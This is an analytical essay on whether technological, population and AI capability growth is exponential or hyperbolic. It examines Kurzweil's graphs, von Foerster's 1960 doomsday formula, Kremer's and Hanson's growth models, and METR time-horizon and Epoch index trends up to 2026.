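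It is only a sign, though. The equation dA/dt = A·log A gives double-exponential growth, where the growth rate grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. Its slope on this graph is 1/log A, which is 0.14 when A is a thousand and 0.07 when A is a million. Over a limited range, the curve looks just like a hyperbola with p slightly above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that measurements over a finite range can't confirm or rule out an end date without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, because whether there is one depends on how growth behaves at all higher levels.

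Measurement error is also a problem, because a growth rate is calculated from the difference between two levels. If each level could be off by 3%, a true growth rate of 10% could appear as anything from 4% to 17%. Errors of this size would hide most of the pattern in the table.

The slope also has to be measured over a period when human labour and computing power stayed fixed. If the workforce was growing, a feedback loop well below its threshold could still produce a flat line.

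### Kurzweil's two graphs

In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technological progress accelerates. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, using an ordinary time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis. Exponential growth would have been a straight line on this graph, but the points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. Kurzweil called this a double exponential and noted that growth rates would stay finite.

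*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), derives the same curve from a feedback loop. It assumes that computing speed is proportional to knowledge, that knowledge grows in proportion to computing speed times the resources devoted to it, and that those resources grow exponentially. The loop is exactly at its threshold, p = 1, and has a growing input. The appendix acknowledges that any p above 1 would produce infinity at a finite date, but sets that case aside because matter and energy are finite and because the data match a double exponential.

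Kurzweil's three doubling times are far too few to establish the second reason. If one-year doublings began in 1966, the growth rate tripled between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, while speed per dollar doubled about 32 times. The slope of growth rate against level is then about 0.05, which would fit a hyperbola with p = 1.05 equally well. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), the physicist Theodore Modis pointed out that Kurzweil found double exponentials only after dividing by price. In Modis's view, performance and cost each follow an S-shaped curve, and the ratio of two such curves can grow faster or slower than an exponential, depending on their details.

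Kurzweil's other famous graph plots milestones such as the origin of life, agriculture and the computer. The horizontal axis is the time before the present, and the vertical axis is the time until the next milestone. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points form a nearly straight line descending toward the present. An early version appeared in the 2001 essay, and one version in the book is titled "Countdown to Singularity".

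The graph seems to predict that milestones will soon arrive without pause. Kevin Drum noted in the Washington Monthly in 2005 that the line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Extended to 2005, it implied a revolutionary invention about once a week. Kevin Kelly's Technium essay *The Singularity Is Always Near* attributes this to the logarithmic axis of time before the present, which always shrinks toward "now". Benjamin Franklin could therefore have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was arriving then.

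Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a line can be extended only on a graph with an ordinary time axis, and only after checking that the technology won't hit a limit. He meant the milestone graph to show that change had accelerated in the past. This answers Drum well, but it also means that the graph is not evidence for any date, including Kurzweil's own forecast of 2045.

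Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, tried to get a date from the milestones by replacing "time before the present" with time left until an adjustable end date. The best fit put the end date in 2029 and the rate of milestones per year at 2.054 divided by the years left, with an R² of 0.999. Korotayev concluded that Kurzweil had mistaken a hyperbola for an exponential. However, the invented data above had an equally high R² and no end date. Shifting the end date by 20 years also makes no visible difference to where events from thousands or millions of years ago fall on the graph, so the estimated date depends on the last few milestones.

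A deeper problem is how people choose milestones. In Korotayev's formula, the wait for the next milestone is about half of the time left, so three or four milestones occur each time the time left shrinks tenfold. Someone who listed three or four events from between 10,000 and 1,000 years ago, as many from between 1,000 and 100 years ago, and so on back to the Big Bang would get the same line whatever had actually happened. People do tend to know the recent past in more detail. The lists also follow human ancestors, although the ancestors of cows went through similar branchings.

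Modis, who had assembled the data for the book's graphs, bluntly criticized its quality. Of the fourteen sets of milestones, one came without dates, which Modis filled in, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other twelve sets heavily influenced both. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the sets as a fifteenth and, according to Modis, presented all fifteen as independent sources.

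Korotayev's work partly answers this objection. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a list of milestones from entirely different sources, and its best-fitting end date was 2027, so one person's guesses didn't create the pattern. But both compilers looked back from the same moment in history and may share a bias toward recent events.

New milestones would be a better test. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the milestones an exponential trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. An S-shaped curve predicted the next one around 2033. This depends on what Modis counted as a milestone, and someone who included advances in deep learning could reach a different result. Korotayev doesn't expect an explosion either, and thinks the years around 2029 are more likely to mark the end of the acceleration and the start of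 a long slowdown.

### Which conclusions survive a change of measure?

All of these graphs require a number for capability, and there is usually more than one reasonable choice. The progress of chess programs, for example, is linear in Elo rating but exponential in the odds of winning. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) put the historical pace at about 50 Elo points a year. A lead of 400 points corresponds to tenfold odds, so the programs multiplied their odds against a fixed opponent by 1.33 every year, doubling them every 2.4 years.

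Princeton CITP used the linear version to argue against an intelligence explosion, since exponential improvements in computers and algorithms had produced only linear gains in skill. When readers objected to the choice of scale, it replied that Elo is the natural one because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. Ord considers the odds of winning more fundamental. Neither argument settles whether a loop would run away, because that depends on how much one gain in skill helps with the next, and changing the scale changes how both gains are described.

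The algebra is simplest for powers. Suppose one laboratory measures capability as A and another as B = A^c, with c positive. If dA/dt = k·A^p, then

dB/dt = c·k·B^(1 + (p−1)/c)

The second laboratory's exponent is 1 + (p−1)/c. If p is 1.5, it finds 1.25 with c = 2, and 2 with c = 0.5. Changing c never moves the exponent across 1, so both laboratories agree on whether growth is hyperbolic, exponential or slower, and on the end date if there is one. The returns r are multiplied by c and φ is divided by c, so r·φ stays the same. An estimate of r from one measure therefore can't be combined with an estimate of φ from another.

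Tadepalli avoids the problem by relating growth to cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated work, rather than the level of technology, which has no natural units. In the notation used here, each 1% of additional research changes the growth rate by about r·φ − 1 per cent. Replacing A with any power of A doesn't change this figure.

Taking the logarithm of a measure turns exponential growth into linear growth, as in chess, and double-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. Whether progress counts as super-exponential can therefore depend on the choice of measure.

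Ord shows that changing the measure of capability doesn't change whether it reaches infinity in finite time. If A goes to infinity at a certain date, so does log A, though it grows much more slowly and no longer follows a hyperbola. The same holds for any two measures where one can't grow without limit unless the other does too. People who disagree about the right scale for intelligence can still agree on whether a given model leads to infinity in finite time.

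This fails to hold when one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't. For example, a system might fail at 10% of its tasks and improve by one percentage point a month. Its failure rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero after ten months. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, rises to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite at ten. That growth is exactly hyperbolic, with p = 2, but at the end date the system only stops making mistakes on those tasks. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this, so even an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence.

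## Has long-run human growth followed a hyperbola?

World population grew roughly hyperbolically from about 1700 until the 1970s, probably because of a feedback loop between people and ideas. This is the best historical evidence that such a loop can produce super-exponential growth. The evidence for earlier millennia is much weaker. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children, and population fell below the curve about thirty years before it reached infinity.

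### The doomsday formula of 1960

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in *Science* titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola with p = 2, where population doubles each time the years left halve. The formula's typical error was about 7%.

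The paper also gave a reason for the curve. Animals that can't communicate mostly compete as their numbers grow, but people can cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster.

The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did.

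The next table compares the formula with estimates used in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993). The 2026 figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

| Year | Estimated population (millions) | Formula (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 95 |
| 1000 | 265 | 187 |
| 1500 | 425 | 362 |
| 1800 | 900 | 833 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 1,481 |
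| 1960 | 3,019 | 2,792 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 3,969 |
| 1990 | 5,333 | 5,034 |
| 2026 | 8,300 | 205,000 (on 1 January) |

The forecast did well for three decades, and if anything it was too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the end date. After that, population quickly fell behind.

Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). The formula gave only 1.7% for 1968, so population was pulling ahead of the curve. Actual growth fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s, but population was by then far enough above the curve to stay above it for about twenty more years.

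A hyperbola can therefore fit a long stretch of history and still fail well before its end date. Von Foerster's team had two millennia of data and extended their curve by only 67 years. But under their formula, the population doubled about five times in those two millennia and had to double infinitely many times in the next 67 years. The data were also consistent with more than one end date. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a hyperbola ending around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

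### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer's model derives the hyperbola from two assumptions. The first is that technology limits population, as Thomas Malthus argued. When better farming raises incomes, population grows until incomes fall back to where they started. The second is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Since any number of people can use an invention, twice as many people produce twice as many useful ideas.

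Let A be the level of technology, N the population and m the share of output that goes to landowners. Land is fixed, so income per person is A/N^m, which falls as the population grows. If income always returns to the same level, N^m must rise in proportion to A, so N is proportional to A^(1/m). Kremer considers one-third a generous value for m. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

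If ideas arrive in proportion to population, technology grows at the rate c·N, where c is a constant. Population grows 1/m times as fast, so

dN/dt = (c/m)·N²

This is a hyperbola with p = 2, as in the 1960 formula.

This simple version leaves out duplicated work and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With both included, the growth rate of population is proportional to N^(λ − mβ), so growth is hyperbolic only if λ is above mβ. This is the earlier condition λφ > β, with 1/m in place of φ. If λ is 1 and m is one-third, a β of 3 puts the loop exactly at its threshold, where growth is only exponential. Jones later found a β of about 3 for the US economy.

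Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between one million BC and 1990. For each additional billion people, annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Starting from the 1960 population, a hyperbola with this coefficient reaches infinity in about 2023.

The close fit depends heavily on the last two centuries, because earlier growth rates were so small that even large relative errors in them barely affect it. If the annual growth rate rose by 0.52 percentage points per billion people, the increase from 4 million people in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 would have taken about 47,000 years, not 10,000. The next increase, to 545 million in 1600, would have taken about 770 years, half the actual time. Growth was thus much faster than the hyperbola implies before AD 1 and much slower from then until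 1600. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* finds that population initially grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,100 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700.

### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's second test compares regions instead of time periods. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut most contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced faster because they started with more people. The last column below gives the model's predictions when the strength of this effect is set to match the Old World.

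| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by land area. The Americas had cities and farming, mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even boomerangs and bone tools. The population of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer puts the probability of five regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 120.

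The sizes match less well. The prediction for the Americas is about six times too low, and matching the Old World requires a feedback about six times stronger than the one in the regression. Kremer suggests that differences in land quality and underestimates of early population may explain the mismatch. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking without any effect of population on ideas. The comparison supports a link between population and invention, but five regions are too few to show that growth was hyperbolic.

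### Why the loop broke

The 1960 formula failed because von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", as Cohen told Gibbs. Demographers call the shift from large to small families the demographic transition.

In Kremer's full model, the feedback loop itself eventually leads to smaller families. Population can grow only so fast while technology keeps accelerating, so technology eventually grows faster than population and incomes rise. Higher incomes at first mean more surviving children. But as incomes keep rising, parents' time becomes more valuable and they spend more on educating each child, so they have fewer children, and better technology raises incomes instead of population.

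A calibration in the same paper, with λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6 in both eras, shows how much difference this makes. As long as technology determines population, growth is hyperbolic with p = 2. Once population grows at n = 1% a year regardless of technology, technology grows at a steady rate of λn/β, or 2% a year. Research works the same way in both cases, but in the second, technology no longer affects the number of researchers.

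### A smooth curve or a series of steps?

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, instead describes an economy that grows exponentially most of the time and occasionally switches to a much faster exponential. The growth rate changes abruptly at each switch, but output is still continuous, meaning it doesn't skip any levels.

Hanson fitted this model to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and is moving toward doubling every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

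Part of this advantage comes from flexibility, since the model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. In a harder test, a version that adds up four exponentials used only data up to 1900 and predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth. World output has also not reached that version's six-year doubling time, taking 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

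Hanson also extrapolated from past switches between growth rates. If the next switch speeds up growth as much as earlier ones did, the economy would double every couple of weeks, and the change could come within a century. But the human record contains only two such switches, to farming and to industry. Hanson's third comparison is between the growth of animal brains and that of the human economy, which are very different things.

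In Roodman's model, growth tends to speed up as world output rises, but random shocks can push it off course for centuries. Of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one exploded by 3000 BC, while others had not exploded by AD 5000. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median explosion date is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. That range covers random shocks and uncertainty about the fitted numbers, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong.

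There are good reasons to think the hyperbolic model is wrong. Roodman repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were correct, the high and low values would be mixed together rather than grouped in runs. Output would also have to grow by about 11% a year from 2019 to reach the $500 trillion that the fitted hyperbola gives for 2037, but it grew by less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019.

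The model therefore doesn't explain the recent slowdown. Roodman allows that the slowdown could be permanent or a pause of about a century. He takes the model's explosion as a sign that the economy is unstable, not as a forecast. When he added natural resources to a related model, output took off and then collapsed as the resources ran out.

Hanson's steps explain the pattern of misses better. A switch to a faster exponential would first put output above a smooth curve fitted to the past. Output would later fall below the curve, because growth would stay steady while the curve kept accelerating. *A note on historical economic growth* presents both readings as possible. The difference matters for AI because a smooth hyperbola would give some warning of the next acceleration, while a new growth mode might give very little.

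### How much can the ancient data show?

Kremer's world population figures for dates before 200 BC are estimates based on archaeology and anthropology. Most of them come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who defended their early estimates by writing that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often" (quoted by Roodman).

Kremer answers that random errors would hide the pattern, not create it. An estimate that is too low makes the next period's growth look too high, so small populations would seem to grow fast. Three other sets of population estimates also show growth rising with population. This evidence makes it hard to doubt that growth was faster in 1900 than in 5000 BC. It helps much less in choosing between a hyperbola and a few exponentials, because that choice depends on when growth sped up, not just whether it did.

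The studies are also less independent than they look, and their agreement mostly shows that they used similar data. Hanson's output figures come from an economist who calculated early output from population, using Kremer's numbers for much of the record. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) also takes its population figures from Kremer. All of the studies describe the same history, which has many data points but only two large accelerations.

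### Could AI workers restore the loop?

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, observe that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* discusses a broader version, about the whole economy. It argues that growth has been steady for a century because population stopped growing in line with output. If companies could build AI and robot workers, higher output would again lead to a larger workforce, as it did before the demographic transition.

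Today a company can double its factories but can't manufacture people to work in them. With robots it could double both, which would roughly double output. That alone would give faster exponential growth. Growth becomes super-exponential if the new workers also produce inventions, because more workers then produce more inventions, which make each worker more productive. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can substitute very effectively for labour.

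Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a narrow assumption. If output rises even slightly less than in proportion to machines and other inputs that people can accumulate, diminishing returns eventually set in. This objection is strong against a model with machines and no inventions, but weaker when inventions are part of the feedback loop. In Kremer's model, fixed land reduces the return to each extra worker, yet growth is hyperbolic over a wide range of parameter values because new technology more than makes up for it. Whether AI could do the same depends on how hard new ideas are to find.

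Many economists doubt the premise that AI will replace workers. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that most of them model AI as a tool that complements people, and that faster growth doesn't seem to be priced into financial markets. It replies that most arguments against explosive growth amount to claims that sufficiently autonomous robots won't exist. That is a fair description of the disagreement, but the historical record can't settle it, because the record covers what happened when output produced more people, not how completely machines could replace them.

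Capable machines would make the old feedback loop possible again but wouldn't guarantee it. Population stopped growing hyperbolically while technology was still improving, because people no longer used their extra wealth to have more children. Similarly, the loop would continue only if the owners of AI systems kept spending the proceeds on more AI workers and governments let them.

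## Do measures of AI capability grow exponentially or faster?

The main measures of AI capability have grown at least exponentially since 2019, and progress sped up around 2024. The data don't yet show whether it sped up once or is still speeding up. The best-known measure, METR's time horizon, used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. But most of these measures combine better software with more computing power, so even a proven acceleration wouldn't by itself show a feedback loop.

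### How METR measures a time horizon

METR researchers Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon because ordinary benchmark scores reveal little about what an AI system can do in practice. They first measured how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours would give four hours. AI systems then try each task six times, and METR fits a curve to their success rates:

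probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives 50% success.

An AI model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, depends heavily on the required success rate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%. A curve through these two points would give about 13 minutes for 90%.

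A 14-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 14 hours. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

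METR also times people who are new to each task, like a newly hired contractor, and who would probably be faster with an insider's knowledge. Unlike much real work, the tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can check.

### The trend from 2019 to 2026

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models.

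| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for models before 2023) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter in later periods with either set of tasks. But the change of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

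METR's tasks then became too easy to measure the newest models precisely. To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time, and few of its tasks were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those, using estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, with a 95% range of 2.8 to 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

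Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work.

METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 110 days.

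The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of companies' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results and works best where a program can check them. The short doubling times may therefore apply mainly to work that a program can check.

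METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR overestimates every human time by the same factor, all the horizons are too long, but they still double at the same pace. An error that varies with task length could change the doubling time, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

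### One exponential, two exponentials or a curve?

The first possibility is that the horizon has followed a single exponential since 2019 and that noise explains the shorter doubling times. METR found in March 2025 that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but that comparison predates most of the evidence for acceleration.

A second possibility is a kink, with one exponential until about 2024 and a steeper one since. The cause could be that companies began spending a much larger share of their training budgets on reinforcement learning. That share can't rise above 100%, so this source of extra growth would eventually run out.

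The third possibility is super-exponential growth, in which doubling times keep getting shorter. The drop from 196 to 131 to 89 days is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A kink would produce the same pattern, because each later period leaves out more of the slow years.

Progress since Opus 4.5 offers a rough test of these trends. The model came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5.3 hours. Over the next 12 months, doubling every 196 days would have raised the record to about 19 hours, every 131 days to about 36, and every 89 days to about 90. The reported horizon of a working week is about 40 hours, so the 131-day trend came closest. However, the true horizon of Opus 4.5 could have been anywhere between 2.8 and 12 hours. The 196-day trend starting from 12 hours and the 89-day trend starting from 2.8 hours would both have reached between 40 and 50 hours.

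Looking for acceleration within the fast period is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025. Over the nine months from then to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, nearly the same as the 3.6 months in the latest update. This slightly favors a kink over continuing acceleration, but both models' horizons could be wrong by a factor of about two.

Tasks also don't get steadily harder for AI as the time they take humans increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

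This makes the acceleration look larger. The record rose from about 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost two years later, and much of that rise was in the easy range. The next fivefold rise was entirely in the harder range and took nine months.

### The super-exponential forecast in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a forecast in which each doubling of METR's time horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the last. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

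If the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fixed share s, infinitely many doublings fit into D/s months. With illustrative values of four months for D and 10% for s, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This growth is hyperbolic, with p of about 1.15. The next table starts both curves at five hours.

| Months | Steady four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
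|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 | 40 hours | 52 hours |
| 18 | 113 hours | 255 hours |
| 24 | 320 hours | 2,100 hours |
| 30 | 905 hours | 46,000 hours |
| 40 | 5,120 hours | infinite |

The curves differ by less than the measurement error after a year, but after two and a half years one has reached about half a working year and the other more than twenty working years.

The time horizon's doubling time may shrink because long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes. As Todd explains, an AI system that has learned these skills well enough for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. The doubling time would then shrink even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, so super-exponential growth in the horizon is not in itself a sign of the feedback loop.

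One of Todd's readers objected that people don't work this way. A junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well isn't automatically as good as a senior developer at guiding a project with a million lines of code. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the skills transfer completely, but the forecast depends only on each doubling being somewhat easier than the last.

Another objection is that the forecast was too high. In a discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a reader noted that GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, whereas the super-exponential line in "AI 2027" reached four hours by the end of that year. The reader was right to be sceptical, since Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only about an hour in February 2026. But Todd estimated, from other test scores, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would reach about six hours that spring. If so, the forecast was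 only a few months early, which is stronger evidence against its starting point and growth rate than against the shape of its curve.

Supporters also argue that growth must become super-exponential if AI systems are ever to succeed more than half the time at tasks of every length. The systems' time horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show when the change would come, which could be very late.

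### What would an infinite time horizon mean?

An infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI system's success rate stays at 50% or higher however long the task is. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of human work that a task requires. If the chance is 5%, it completes 14-hour tasks half the time. At 1% the horizon is 69 hours, and at 0.1% it is about 690. If the system learns to catch every mistake, the horizon becomes infinite. Yet going from a 0.1% chance to zero hardly changes what it can do in any one hour. It might be no faster or more inventive than before, and still be unable to solve problems that people can't solve.

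The result also holds only for the kind of task that METR tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For September 2026, the projected horizon at 80% success is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October.

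This is strong evidence against reading the time horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but weaker evidence about the growth curve. Staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. Some requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of them are, no system could reach 80% success.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

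Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks (37, by Todd's count) into a single scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. Its statistical method estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, so that a model's chance of success depends on the gap between the two.

As with chess ratings, a steady gain in points means exponential growth in the odds of success. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so its percentage growth rate has no meaning, but the number of points gained per year can be compared.

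Epoch AI believes that a faster trend began in early 2024, around the time METR's time horizon began doubling faster. The similar timing makes it less likely that the acceleration comes only from METR's choice of tasks. It does little to distinguish a single change in the growth rate from continuous acceleration, because both would show faster progress after 2024.

METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's own version of the index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

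One company's progress can be a misleading guide to the industry's, however. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. Outside analysts converted the same data to Epoch's scale, which also includes models from OpenAI and Google, and found that the model was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on that scale, so the model may have been an unusually large advance for the company but a typical one for the industry. Todd also suggests that Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of computing power for the model, which would bring later progress forward without making the following models arrive sooner.

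Adding companies' revenues together can also make growth appear to accelerate. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Over this period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If two companies grow exponentially at different steady rates, their combined revenue curves upward on a logarithmic graph because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total. The curve straightens once that company accounts for nearly all of it.

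### Algorithmic efficiency and inference prices

Algorithmic efficiency is the closest measure of software quality. It records how much less computing power developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 mentioned earlier amounts to about 2.5-fold a year. But Tadepalli finds that published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten, far too much to detect an acceleration. That uncertainty also affects every estimate of the returns to research effort.

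The inference price is what customers pay to run a model at a given level of performance. It falls when software becomes more efficient, but also when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Todd reports that the price of renting computing power used to fall by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026.

Suppose software for running models becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year. If hardware rental prices fell by 30% a year, the same output would get about 3.6 times cheaper each year. If rental prices rose by 30% a year instead, it would get only 1.9 times cheaper. The fall in inference prices could therefore slow sharply while software improved as fast as ever. The reverse can also happen, so faster price declines alone don't show that software progress has sped up.

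### How much of the growth comes from software?

The time horizon and the ECI measure finished models, so they can rise because developers use more computing power, better software or both. Researchers commonly separate the two by multiplying computing power by software efficiency, which gives "effective compute". Doubling the efficiency counts the same as doubling the computing power.

Suppose developers quadruple the computing power used in training every year, and software becomes 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, which is about 3.3 doublings. Two of these come from computing power and 1.3 from software, so software accounts for about 40% of the growth. Suppose also that the time horizon depends only on effective compute and doubles every 3.6 months. If computing power stopped growing but software kept improving at the same rate, the time horizon would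 double about every nine months.

The published doubling times come from years in which human labour and computing power both grew rapidly. That growth can keep progress exponential even if the software feedback loop is weak. A sudden increase in spending could cause a kink in the trend. To find the feedback exponent p, researchers would have to subtract the contribution of these inputs, which would require a much better estimate of software efficiency.

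### How soon could data tell the curves apart?

Even with perfect records, an observer would have to wait through much of an explosion to be confident that it was happening. Li and colleagues calculate the length of this wait in a model where improvements arrive at random and each one multiplies software quality by the same factor. Improvements arrive at a constant average rate during steady exponential growth, while in an explosion each one makes the next arrive sooner on average.

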